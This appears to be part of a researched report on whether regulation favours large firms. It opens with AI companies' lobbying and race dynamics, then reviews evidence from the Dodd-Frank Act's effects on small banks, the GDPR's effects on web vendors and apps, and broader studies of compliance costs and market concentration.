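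Critics read the same post as an admission of how much influence one company has. Amodei wrote that he had personally drafted alternatives to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and called the governor about it. After California passed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he believes it played a key part in Illinois's law. This supports the premise that large firms take part more. It is weaker evidence about who benefits, because by his account the other large companies detested SB 1047, and Anthropic has since paid for opposition to Leading the Future, a political group that fights AI regulation. Large developers that disagree this much are not capturing the rules together, though one of them could still be seeking an advantage over the rest.

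A developer may also ask for rules that bind it because it fears losing its market to a rival if it slows down alone. A rule would slow everyone. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes the economist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, co-author of the model of the race to artificial general intelligence mentioned earlier, as saying that "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". VandeHei and Allen note that OpenAI's leaders and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also called for limits on the day that Amodei's essay appeared. Companies would be expected to do this if they all felt the same pressure, but also if they all hoped to keep out start-ups.

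*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why the laboratories need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, and Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. But a company that can delay for six weeks might not be able to delay for six months while its rivals carry on, and Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

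The two motives would lead a company to favor different rules. A company that wants relief from the race needs to bind the few rivals that could overtake it, and gains nothing from a rule that covers a start-up fine-tuning someone else's model. A mandatory wait of equal length would suit it, because a laboratory a month ahead would stay a month ahead but couldn't use its new model to widen the lead during the wait. A company that wants to keep out newcomers would prefer a low threshold, no revenue limit and expensive audits. Anthropic's leaked draft had a low threshold, but the California law the company supported has a high one and a revenue limit, so Anthropic's record doesn't settle which motive is stronger.

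## What happened to small banks after the Dodd-Frank Act

American bankers complained that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed fixed costs that only large firms could absorb, long before David Sacks made the same complaint about AI laws. Economists have had sixteen years to study what followed the act.

Congress passed the Act in response to the 2008 financial crisis. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to supervise loans and other services for consumers, gave regulators a procedure for winding up large financial companies that fail, and tightened mortgage rules. Congress told regulators to write 398 sets of rules, which left technical questions, such as how much capital a bank of a given size should hold, to agencies with specialist staff. By July 2012 the agencies had finished 119 of the 398. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress,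 concluded in *Community Banks and Credit Unions* (2012) that the Act's effect on small banks would depend largely on rules still to come. For several years, then, small banks faced policy uncertainty more than ambiguous rules, because much of what the law would require had not been decided.

*Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act* (Hogan, 2019) reports that the number of restrictions in federal banking regulations rose from 28,875 in 2009 to 53,974 in 2016. The count comes from a database that searches for words such as "must" and "shall", so it doesn't measure how clear the rules are. "Must report promptly" and "must report within 15 days" would each add one to the count.

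Many of the toughest requirements applied only to banks above a certain size. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run annual stress tests, which estimate its losses in a hypothetical crisis. It also had to report to the new Bureau and accept a cap on the fees it charged shops for debit card payments. Above $50 billion, it had to meet further capital and liquidity requirements and file a yearly plan for its own orderly closure. Community banks, which take deposits and lend locally and usually have less than $10 billion in assets, were exempt from these requirements but still had to follow other new rules, such as those on mortgages.

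### Compliance costs by size of bank

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) surveys community banks every year about their compliance costs. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems 2025), by the CSBS's chief economist, matches the answers from 2015 to 2024 with the banks' financial reports. Between 370 and 606 banks answered each year, about a tenth of all American banks. Each bank estimated how much of its spending in five categories went to compliance. Siems compared the smallest quarter of respondents, which had less than $188 million in assets in 2024, with the largest quarter, which had more than $922 million.

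| Type of spending | Share due to compliance, smallest quarter | Share due to compliance, largest quarter | Years (of 10) with a significant gap at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% | 10 |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% | 10 |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% | 9 |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% | 10 |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% | 1 |

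In four of the five categories, the smallest banks consistently attributed a larger share of their spending to compliance than larger banks did. The surveys began five years after the Act and cover all banking regulation, so they cannot show how much of the gap existed before 2010.

The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) used dollar amounts from an earlier round of the same survey. It included 2014 figures for 469 banks, after excluding those with missing or unusable answers. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7 percent of their noninterest expenses (all costs except interest). Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9 percent.

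If compliance were a purely fixed cost, both groups would have spent the same number of dollars, but the larger banks spent eleven times as much. Dividing the average amounts by the average shares suggests that noninterest expenses were about $1.88 million at the smaller banks and $62.1 million at the larger ones. A fixed cost of $113,000 per bank, plus 2.7 cents for every dollar of noninterest expenses, would fit both groups:

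113,000 + 0.0272 × 1.88 million ≈ 164,000

113,000 + 0.0272 × 62.1 million ≈ 1.8 million.

The fixed part of compliance costs comes to 6 percent of noninterest expenses for the smaller banks and 0.2 percent for the larger ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from a line through only two averages, but it suggests that the fixed cost of complying with all banking regulations combined was perhaps the cost of one or two employees.

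*The State and Fate of Community Banking* (Lux and Greene, 2015) cites a Minneapolis Fed simulation of what would happen if every bank with less than $50 million in assets hired two more people. Median profitability would fall by 0.45 percentage points, and a third of these banks would become unprofitable.

Poor compliance does not seem to explain why large banks spend relatively less on it. The St. Louis economists looked at the confidential ratings that supervisors give each bank's management, which partly reflect compliance with the law, and found that larger banks tended to have better ratings.

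A later St. Louis Fed study pooled surveys from 2014 to 2016 and covered more than 1,000 banks. According to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, compliance made up nearly 10 percent of noninterest expenses at the smallest banks and just over 5 percent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets. The smallest banks' share was about twice as large, compared with three times as large in the 2014 data. The size of the gap depends a good deal on which banks respond to the survey.

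### How far to trust the figures

All of these figures are the banks' own estimates. A small bank that wants lighter regulation has a reason to exaggerate, as the St. Louis Fed economists acknowledge, and banks with strong feelings about compliance may be more likely to fill in the survey. Bankers also have to decide how much of an employee's time to count as compliance, when some of it goes to tasks the bank would do anyway, such as checking borrowers' incomes.

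The banks' accounts are an independent check, although they do not list compliance separately. Hogan and Scott Burns estimated that noninterest expenses across American banking rose by about $64.5 billion a year after 2010. Hogan reports that spending on both salaries and outside services rose by a larger percentage at banks with less than $10 billion in assets than at bigger ones. But other changes after 2010, such as the spread of mobile banking, could also have raised spending, especially on data processing.

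*Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) finds that the same noninterest expenses, measured against assets, fell at community banks after the recession of 2007–09. They later rose but stayed below historic levels. This is consistent with Hogan's figure if the banks' assets grew faster than their spending. The finding suggests that compliance costs were not large enough to reverse a long decline in the cost of running a bank relative to its assets.

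The survey is still fairly strong evidence of a cost gap between small and large banks, even if banks exaggerated. If every bank had reported double its true costs, the ratio between small and large banks would be unchanged. The gap would be false only if the smallest banks exaggerated much more than banks with $1 billion in assets. That is possible, but there is no obvious reason for it, since both groups benefit from lighter rules.

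### Legal bills

Legal spending is the only category in which Siems found no consistent gap between small and large banks, though it is where the extra cost would most naturally appear if vague rules were especially expensive for small banks. In 2017, the smallest banks attributed 31.1 percent of their legal expenses to compliance and the largest 20.6 percent. In the other nine years, the difference was between 0.2 and 3.6 percentage points and was never statistically significant.

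In the St. Louis Fed's dollar figures, legal spending on compliance took up roughly the same share of noninterest expenses at banks of every size. Hogan similarly estimates that legal fees rose by $12.4 billion a year at large banks and by almost $1 billion at small ones. The small banks held about 10 percent of the industry's assets but accounted for only about 7 percent of the increase. However, the large banks were also fighting lawsuits over the mortgage crisis in those years, so not all of their increase came from the Dodd-Frank Act.

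These results weaken the claim that interpreting rules costs small firms proportionally more, but they don't refute it. Because legal bills jump when a bank is in court, a real gap of a few points would be hard to detect among a few hundred banks. The smallest banks reported the higher share in all ten years, averaging 21.9 percent against 19.0 percent, so a small gap may exist.

Small banks may also take their questions to consultants instead of lawyers. Consulting shows the widest gap, between 19.8 and 34.0 percentage points. Lux and Greene asked Continuity Control, a company that handles compliance questions for community banks, which rules most often prompted its clients to call. Changes to the rules on disclosing loan terms came first, followed by changes to the rules on modifying mortgages. Presumably some callers wanted to know what the rules meant and others wanted help with forms.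 A survey that counts both as "consulting" can't separate the cost of a vague rule from the cost of a clear but complicated one.

Large banks are more likely to employ in-house lawyers, whose salaries count as personnel spending. Moving those salaries into the legal category would raise large banks' legal spending and reduce small banks' apparent disadvantage in personnel.

### The long decline of community banks

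Lux and Greene made the best-known case that the Act sped up consolidation. They counted 10,329 banking organisations with less than $10 billion in assets in 1994 and 6,094 in 2014. Over the same period, these organisations' share of American banking assets fell from about 41 percent to 18 percent, while the five largest banks' share rose from about 18 percent to 46 percent. Community banks lost 6 percent of their market share between mid-2006 and mid-2010, which included the crisis, and more than 12 percent in the four years after the Act. Lux and Greene conclude that regulation was accelerating consolidation "for the wrong reasons".

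The comparison depends heavily on its starting point. Community banks' market share fell from 41 to 18 percent over twenty years, an average loss of about 4 percent of their share a year. After the Act, they lost 12 or 13 percent of their share over four years, or about 3 percent a year. That was faster than during the crisis but slower than their average over the whole period. Their share fell unusually slowly during the crisis, probably because some of the larger banks were in serious trouble.

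The Act also did not increase the largest banks' share. Lux and Greene found that the share of the five largest banks grew by 18.4 percent between 2006 and 2010, but four years after the Act it was almost the same as in the quarter before the Act. The share that community banks lost after 2010 therefore went mainly to mid-sized banks. A national HHI would have changed little, even though hundreds of small banks disappeared.

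Some of the loss may come from banks outgrowing the community-bank category rather than shrinking. When a bank grows from $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, or two $6 billion banks merge, their assets no longer count towards the community-bank total. The number of organisations above $10 billion rose from 73 to 100 between 1994 and 2014.

The decline in the number of banks also began long before the Act. GAO found that the number of banks with less than $10 billion in assets fell by more than half between 1985 and 2010, to 7,551. It attributes this largely to mergers, which became easier as federal law let banks expand across a wider area. The most important change was a 1994 act that allowed interstate mergers throughout the country from 1997. Banks had a reason to merge because a larger bank costs less to run per dollar of assets.

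The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, argued in a 2014 study that worries about consolidation were overstated. The number of banks fell most steeply among the smallest, while the number with between $100 million and $10 billion in assets grew. When a community bank closed, another community bank nearly always bought it. Lux and Greene reply that the FDIC never examined the cost of regulation. That is a fair criticism of the FDIC's explanation of why banks merged, but it doesn't change the evidence about who bought them.

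Bankers often blame regulation. Lux and Greene cite a 2012 survey in which 38 percent of community banks gave regulatory change as a reason for mergers and acquisitions, the most common answer. In a later survey that Banking Exchange reported in 2018, 85 percent of bankers said regulatory costs were important when they considered offers for their bank. But an owner may have several reasons to sell, including retirement and a good price, and regulation is an easy one to mention. Even CSBS's *Too Small to Scale*, a summary of Siems's research, calls regulation "not the only culprit".

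Minneapolis Fed researchers found that consolidation tends to pick up in the five years after major changes in banking law, but they stressed how difficult it is to confirm a link, as Lux and Greene acknowledge. Congress usually rewrites banking law after a crisis, when weak banks are looking for buyers anyway.

### The missing new banks

The number of small banks may fall because fewer open, as well as because more close or merge. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, report that investors opened an average of more than 130 new banks a year from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. If the Act caused this drop, it would be a clear case of regulation keeping new firms out of a market.

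Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, offered another explanation. A bank earns much of its income from its interest margin, the difference between the interest it charges and the interest it pays, and that margin shrinks when rates are near zero. New banks suffer most because they have no older loans at higher rates. The correlation between interest margin and the Fed's main interest rate is 0.92 for new banks and 0.65 for small banks that are already open.

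To separate the causes, the study estimates how the chance of a new bank opening in a county depends on interest rates, population, income and other local conditions, using records from 1976 on. It also includes an indicator for every year from 2010 on, to capture anything else that changed after the crisis. The main model, which uses data from 1999 on, predicts 136 new banks in 2006, close to the actual 145. With the interest rates and economic conditions of 2013 but no change in regulation, it predicts 34. By this estimate, 75 percent of the fall would have happened without the Act.

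Adams and Gramlich then reversed the calculation, combining the healthy economy of 2006 with the post-2010 indicator. The model predicts about nine new banks, a fall of 94 percent. This percentage and the earlier one add up to more than 100 because either reason alone would have kept many investors away. The 94 percent is not an estimate of the Act's effect, because the indicator also captures everything else that was different after 2010, such as investors' greater fear of risk. They conclude that regulation alone could explain between none and 93 percent of the decline.

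Existing banks also almost stopped opening branches in new areas. Some observers blamed the lack of new banks on a 2009 FDIC change that required new banks to follow their approved business plans for seven years instead of three. But the change did not apply to existing banks opening branches, so it cannot explain why they almost stopped too.

Later evidence weakens the theory that low interest rates explain why so few new banks opened. The Fed raised its main rate to more than 5 percent in 2023, and community banks' operating income rose markedly. Yet Jones and colleagues report that investors opened only nine banks that year, and fewer than seven a year on average from 2010 to 2024. Either low rates mattered less than the model implied, or something else had begun to deter new banks by the time rates rose.

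Jones and colleagues think technology is why fewer new banks opened. They used national data from 1960 to 2023 to relate the yearly number of new banks to economic growth, interest rates, regulation, technology and population trends. With every factor at its long-run average, their model predicts 182 new banks a year. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in the economy's investment in information technology lowers that prediction by 88, compared with 57 for the capital that new banks start with and 34 for the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Online banking lets an established bank serve a distant town without a branch, so there are fewer places where a new bank would have customers to itself.

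Under the conditions of 2023, the model predicts 16 new banks. A typical cut in the number of pages would add four, and a typical cut in starting capital would add seven. Neither change would bring the number close to the 185 a year that investors opened between 1960 and 2006.

This is less conclusive than it sounds. Investment in information technology has climbed for decades, so the model's estimate for technology could include the effect of anything else that rose with it, such as accumulated regulation. The Federal Register covers the whole economy, so its length is a poor measure of the rules a banker must follow. It is an even worse measure of vagueness, because regulators use more pages when they spell out what a rule means. When Jones and colleagues added a measure of how many customers bank online, the general technology variable was no longer significant, though online banking itself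 had a clear negative effect.

### Banks that stay just below the line

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) estimates the cost of the Act's extra duties from banks' behavior rather than from surveys. These duties begin at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, so a bank that would otherwise grow slightly past one of these thresholds can avoid them by staying below it. The amount of growth banks give up shows how much the duties cost them.

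Before the Act, there were 1.09 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion in assets for every one with $9 billion to $10 billion. Afterwards, there were 0.42. Nothing similar happened at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began, so a preference for round numbers alone does not explain the change.

To turn this into a cost, Alvero and colleagues calculate what a bank loses by shrinking. If d is the natural logarithm of the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold, the share of its profit that it gives up by stopping at the threshold is

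1 − (1 + d)e^(−d).

Banks appear to stay below $10 billion in assets if their preferred size is up to about $11 billion, but not if it is much larger. Stopping at $10 billion costs a bank that would prefer $11 billion about 0.4 percent of its profit, and one that would prefer $15 billion 6.3 percent. The duties that begin at $10 billion must therefore cost about 0.4 percent of profit, since a higher cost would lead banks that prefer larger sizes to stay below the threshold too. The estimate is 0.41 percent at $10 billion, with a further 0.11 percent at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total is about $4.2 million a year, or the salaries of 52 compliance officers.

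Surveys give much higher estimates of the Act's annual cost. Alvero and colleagues cite one that puts it at 9.9 percent of profits and another at 1.8 percent. They suspect that banks exaggerate their costs to win lighter rules. But their method measures only the cost of duties that begin at the two size thresholds. It leaves out every rule that applies to all banks, including the mortgage rules that community banks complain about most, so it is of little use for estimating the cost to a bank with $150 million in assets.

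They also simulated the whole industry with and without the duties. The market share of banks above $50 billion rose, even though they faced the strictest rules, because mid-sized banks held back their growth and fewer small banks entered. But the changes were small. The number of banks fell by 0.18 percent and lending by 0.065 percent. Rules this strict, with these thresholds, could not have produced the consolidation that Lux and Greene describe.

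### Mergers near the thresholds and the 2018 law

The $10 billion threshold also discourages small mergers that only just cross it and favours large ones that go well past it. American banks earn about 1.6 percent of their assets a year, so if a bank with $9 billion in assets bought one with $1.5 billion, the merged bank would earn about $168 million. At 0.41 percent of profit, the new duties would cost it $0.69 million, or nearly 3 percent of the $24 million in acquired profit. If the same bank bought another with $9 billion, the duties would cost $1.18 million, or 0.8 percent of the acquired profit.

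Some bankers appear to have reasoned this way. Lux and Greene cite a 2013 press report of banks going on "buying sprees" once they had crossed $10 billion. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, cited by Alvero and colleagues, found that banks near the thresholds reduced their assets and lending. Neither is a count of mergers. Because the duties cost less than 1 percent of profit, the price of the other bank and the savings from closing overlapping branches would probably decide most deals, except those that leave the combined bank just above a threshold.

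In May 2018 Congress relaxed the Act, ending compulsory stress tests for banks with less than $250 billion in assets, among other changes. Alvero and colleagues estimate that the cost of crossing the $10 billion threshold fell by about half and that the cost of crossing the $50 billion threshold almost disappeared. Fewer banks clustered below these thresholds, though some still did at $10 billion, where the cap on debit card fees remained. This is good evidence that the Act's requirements had caused the clustering, although it comes from only about a year of data.

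The law did less for the smallest banks. Banking Exchange reported that small banks were already exempt from some of the provisions the law relaxed. The gap between the smallest and largest banks in the state supervisors' surveys did not close. In personnel, it narrowed from an average of 5.9 percentage points in the 2015 to 2018 surveys to 5.1 points in the 2019 to 2024 surveys, but in accounting and auditing it widened from 10.7 points to 13.4.

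The number of commercial banks also kept falling, from 4,715 in 2018 to 3,914 in 2024, according to Siems's paper. That is about 3 percent a year, compared with 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. The relief may have slowed the decline a little, but so may the pandemic's emergency lending programmes, which raised small banks' profits.

### Separating vague rules from costly ones

The evidence from banking is good enough to show that complying with regulation has a fixed cost, which burdens small firms more than large ones. It is much less informative about the effects of ambiguous rules, because a bank needs staff to read the rules, file reports and answer inspectors whether the rules are vague or precise. Personnel accounts for more than 60 percent of community banks' compliance spending.

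The best evidence is the timing of the spending. Hogan reports that banks began hiring lawyers and consultants when the Act passed, to prepare for rules that did not yet exist. They hired permanent staff only when the rules took effect, and spending on salaries then rose with the number of rules. This suggests that unsettled law caused a jump in spending on outside advice, but that small banks' disadvantage in personnel costs came mostly from settled rules. Even the early spending reflects policy uncertainty about future rules, not ambiguity in existing ones.

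Adams and Gramlich say that uncertainty over how regulators would interpret and enforce the new rules might have kept investors away. Partly to capture this uncertainty, they used an indicator for the years after 2010, since a count of pages of rules or a capital requirement would have missed it. The indicator also includes the effects of the rules' strictness and the lasting effects of the crisis, and the data can't separate the three.

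Bonaime, Gulen and Ion found that policy uncertainty tends to reduce mergers. Lux and Greene cite a newspaper analysis in which community bank mergers rose by 30 percent between May 2013 and May 2014, when many of the Act's rules were taking effect. This is weak evidence, but if regulation caused the rise, it was more likely through the cost of known rules than through uncertainty about what the rules would be.

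One part of the Act pairs a vague standard with a clearer alternative. It requires mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that a borrower can repay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then defined a "qualified mortgage", and a lender that keeps to the definition is presumed to have met the standard. A large bank that sells standard loans can mostly stay within the definition, but a community bank that lends to a farmer with an irregular income may have to rely on the vague standard. In a Conference of State Bank Supervisors survey that Lux and Greene cite, 15 percent of banks active in mortgages said that at least 80 percent of their home loans would not qualify.

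The available evidence does not establish that ambiguity drove small banks out of mortgages. Home lending by banks with less than $1 billion in assets fell by 7 percent between 2010 and 2014, while larger community banks increased theirs by 16 percent. But most of that divergence came before the mortgage rule took effect in January 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later reported that surveys and regulatory data had not confirmed that the Act reduced mortgage lending, though it did not rule out a later effect. GAO also found that home loans had generally grown as a share of assets at banks of all sizes.

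Siems suggests that researchers could learn more about causes by comparing states that enforce the same requirements differently, or by studying rules that take effect at different times in different places. To isolate the effect of vagueness, they would need a narrower change, such as a regulator publishing guidance on a rule that otherwise stays the same. If small banks' spending on lawyers and consultants then fell by a larger share than large banks', the difference would measure what the vagueness had cost them.

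## What privacy law and other regulation did to market concentration

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer precedent for AI rules than American banking law. It is one broad law for almost every company that handles personal data, and important parts of it are open-ended. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process someone's data. These include the person's consent and the company's own "legitimate interests", which count only if the person's interests or basic rights do not override them. A website that tracked visitors to sell advertising could therefore argue that it needed no consent, although regulators discouraged that reading.

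The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. After that, they could be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. (The AI Act instead uses the lower limit for small firms.) In theory, a website with €1 million in revenue risked a fine of twenty times that. But early enforcement was limited, according to *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022). In one survey, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. No authority fined a website over its cookies, the small files that identify visitors, until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Companies therefore spent two and a half years unsure what the law required and whether anyone would enforce it.

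### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, host videos or count visitors. Vendors usually receive some data about each visitor, so every extra vendor adds to a site's legal risk. Johnson and colleagues scanned more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018 to record which vendors each one used, through a connection that made them look like a visitor from France. One week after enforcement began, the number of ties between websites and vendors had fallen by 15 percent, and three quarters of that fall came within two days of the deadline.

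Websites were more likely to keep their largest vendors. Concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each vendor's percentage share of all these ties. In a hypothetical market where one vendor has 40 percent of the ties, another has 20 percent, and forty small ones have 1 percent each, the HHI is 2,040. If every vendor lost 15 percent of its websites, the index would not change. For it to rise by 17 percent with the same total loss, the two leaders would have to lose about 8 percent of their websites and the small vendors about 26 percent.

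Google and Facebook accounted for much of the rise in concentration. The rise was greatest among vendors that process personal data, as one would expect if the law caused it. It did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, so websites rather than visitors were choosing the big vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept the big vendors because their products were better or because they looked safer legally. Either way, small vendors lost customers because other companies were cautious, regardless of what the small vendors spent on compliance.

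The study measures the effect of making a partly vague law enforceable, so its results do not separate out how much of the 17 percent came from vagueness. The researchers think websites were probably "uncertain about how and how much to comply", but the law's wording was the same on 24 May 2018 as on 26 May. Between those dates, regulators gained the power to impose fines under it. A perfectly clear law that limited data sharing would also have led sites to drop vendors, and they would probably still have dropped the least useful ones first.

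The size of the possible fine seems to have mattered as well. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A large American newspaper that earns 2 percent of its revenue from European readers could be fined twice what it earns from them.

By the end of 2018, the total number of ties and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. Advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely, was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before, down from a peak of 25.3 percent. Vendor use had been growing for more than a decade, so the number of ties might have been even higher without the law. The researchers therefore trust their short-run estimates more. Newly installed privacy tools explain less than 2 percent of the rebound.

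The most likely reason for the rebound is that sites were not punished for breaking the law. Many loaded cookies before visitors had consented, or offered a button marked "OK" and hid the alternative behind another menu. These violations count against Almendares and Gilbert's argument that a vague standard can keep companies compliant when the regulator is weak, since the companies seem to have noticed the weakness within seven months. Vague wording made it easier for them to adopt their own reading of the law, and small vendors recovered along with the large ones.

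### Apps that disappeared or never arrived

The evidence on apps points to a more lasting change. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The paper also models how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. The model predicts that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to users by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

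A fall in the number of apps need not make a market more concentrated. If the apps that left had almost no users, the shares of the others would barely change. The loss of new apps matters more, because some of them could have become rivals to the leaders. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same research, reports that entry fell by 47 percent and that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent. The law therefore did not mainly screen out apps that would have failed anyway, presumably because developers can't tell in advance which apps will do well.

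Vagueness is a weaker explanation for what happened to apps than for what happened to websites. Developers had to let users see, correct and erase their data, and these duties are fairly clear but take time to program. A student whose free app earns €200 a year will withdraw it rather than do two weeks of unpaid work, even if the law is clear. Fear of a fine under an unclear law could lead to the same decision, and the store's records list the withdrawal without the reason for it.

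There is also no obvious control group of apps, because the law applies to any company that serves Europeans, wherever it is based. Other changes in the app market in mid-2018 are therefore hard to rule out as explanations. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, lists the lack of a suitable control group as a main obstacle to studying the GDPR, along with uneven compliance and enforcement.

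### Profits around the world

The most quoted estimate of the GDPR's cost is that companies targeting EU markets lost about 8 percent of their profits on average. It comes from research by Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), whose working paper *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* covers companies in 61 countries and 34 industries. They calculated how much of its output each industry in each country sold to the EU, then checked whether the more exposed companies did worse from 2018 on. Frey and Presidente report the profit figure in their column *The GDPR effect*, along with an average fall of 2 percent in sales. Tech Monitor reports that, in the same research, profits in information technology fell 4.6 percent at large firms and about 12 percent at small ones. It quotes Frey as concluding that the law had led to "greater market concentration".

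The published version, Frey and Presidente's *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024), is much more cautious. It uses data on 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries and leaves EU companies out of the main analysis, because a slump in Europe could otherwise look like an effect of the law. Across all industries, the effect on profits is no longer distinguishable from zero. Among technology companies, exposure to European consumers that was one standard deviation higher went with a 2.1 percent fall in profits. Frey and Presidente do not claim that the law necessarily caused this, since companies with more exposure to Europe could also differ in ways they did not measure.

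In the companies' accounts, one-off expenses rose by about a fifth and spending on employees by about a tenth for the same difference in exposure, while ordinary operating expenses did not change. The fall in profits was already visible in 2017, before anyone could be fined, and had faded by 2019. This pattern fits a one-time cost, such as rebuilding systems or getting legal advice on the new law, but the accounts do not separate legal fees from software spending. The fading is also uncertain, because 2019 supplies only about 5 percent of the data and 2020 almost none.

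Frey and Presidente include EU companies again when they compare companies by size, and the result depends on how they measure size. By sales, small and large companies did equally badly. By number of employees, profits fell about two percentage points more at small companies, and by total assets, only small companies had a significant fall. Frey and Presidente advise caution because the database contains few small or young companies, but the missing companies are probably the ones for which a fixed cost matters most.

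Sales did not change at companies of any size, so the law had not yet shifted market shares among the companies in the data. Lower profits could still push some out of business later, but the database does not reliably show closures, because a company can also disappear from it when the data provider stops covering it.

### Why compliance costs rise and then fall with size

The effects of privacy law might be unusual among regulations. Using American data on regulation as a whole, Trebbi and colleagues found that the share of the wage bill spent on compliance is highest at firms with about 500 employees.

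Exemptions and fixed costs together can produce that peak. Suppose every firm spends 1 percent of its wage bill on basic compliance, and firms with 500 or more employees must also follow a rule that costs $200,000 a year regardless of their size. At an average wage of $50,000, a firm with 499 employees spends 1 percent. A firm with 500 employees has a wage bill of $25 million, so the extra rule raises its spending to 1.8 percent. A firm with 10,000 employees spends 1.04 percent. Real rules begin to apply at many different firm sizes, so the actual rise is gradual. The pattern is consistent with large fixed costs, even though the smallest firms do not spend the largest share.

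Trebbi and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 million job advertisements. Medium-sized firms ask for more compliance skills than small or large firms do when hiring for the same occupation. The difference is clear in finance and retail and less pronounced in manufacturing and utilities.

Their measure counts the wages that firms pay their own staff for compliance work. It includes any extra staff time that unclear rules cause, though not as a separate item, and it excludes what firms pay outside lawyers to interpret those rules. It picks up changes that a count of words such as "shall" and "must" misses or gets backwards. When Congress exempted oil and gas producers from some environmental rules in 2005, the industry's compliance spending fell, but its word count rose because text that removes a duty also contains such words. In 2008, compliance spending at drug manufacturers jumped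 after the regulator tightened its requirements, but the word count missed this, probably because some of the change came through guidance.

### Regulatory costs and market power

Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, makes the strongest claim that regulation concentrates markets. American agencies must estimate what each major rule will cost and state whether it applies to small firms. Singla used machine learning to extract these estimates from federal documents going back to 1970 and added them up by industry. The total reached almost $1 trillion a year by 2018, and environmental rules made up the largest part.

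Singla then compared small and large workplaces within the same industry, state and year. When an industry's regulatory costs double, large workplaces employ 1.4 percent more people and small ones 1.5 percent fewer. Among listed companies, the biggest tenth by sales raise their markups, the gap between price and cost, by about 4 percent relative to the bottom half. Industries also become more concentrated when costs rise faster for small firms than for large ones. Singla estimates that regulation can explain 31 to 37 percent of the rise in market power in the United States.

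Singla calculated that last figure by multiplying the estimated effect by the total growth in regulatory costs and dividing the result by the total growth in market power. This assumes that an effect measured from year to year keeps adding up over decades. The figure also depends on the agencies' own cost forecasts and on how Singla allocated them. Singla treated each rule's cost as fixed and spread it equally over the workplaces it covers, whatever their size. The estimate of $9,093 per employee at small firms, against $5,246 at large ones, therefore partly reflects this assumption. The shift of jobs towards large workplaces is better evidence because it comes from census records.

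Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. Singla cites a 2018 study by Goldschlag and Tabarrok in which regulation had no impact on employment, and suggests that small firms shrink while large ones grow, so the two effects cancel out in industry-wide data. Bailey and Thomas did find fewer new firms and slower job growth in more heavily regulated industries between 1998 and 2011, with hiring held back more at small firms. *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2022) found that 10 percent more restrictions are associated with 0.5 percent fewer firms of every size, but with 0.6 percent lower employment only at small firms. If there are fewer large firms but they employ the same number of workers in total, their average size rises slightly, which is a small move towards concentration. The last two studies both count restrictive words, a method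 that can register deregulation as regulation.

Lobbying records suggest that some large companies expect to gain from regulation. Macedoni and Weinberger trained an algorithm to sort more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the company supported or opposed a regulation. A company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support a restrictive rule than one at the 25th. Philip Morris, for example, backed the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, while smaller cigarette makers fought it. Companies with a lot of money invested in specialised equipment tended to oppose regulation, whatever their sales. Singla studied companies' comments on proposed federal rules and found that large firms generally oppose regulation but push for the rules that hurt small firms. The two studies reached different conclusions about the typical large firm,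 but both found that the details of a rule matter to it.

### Ranking the evidence on ambiguity

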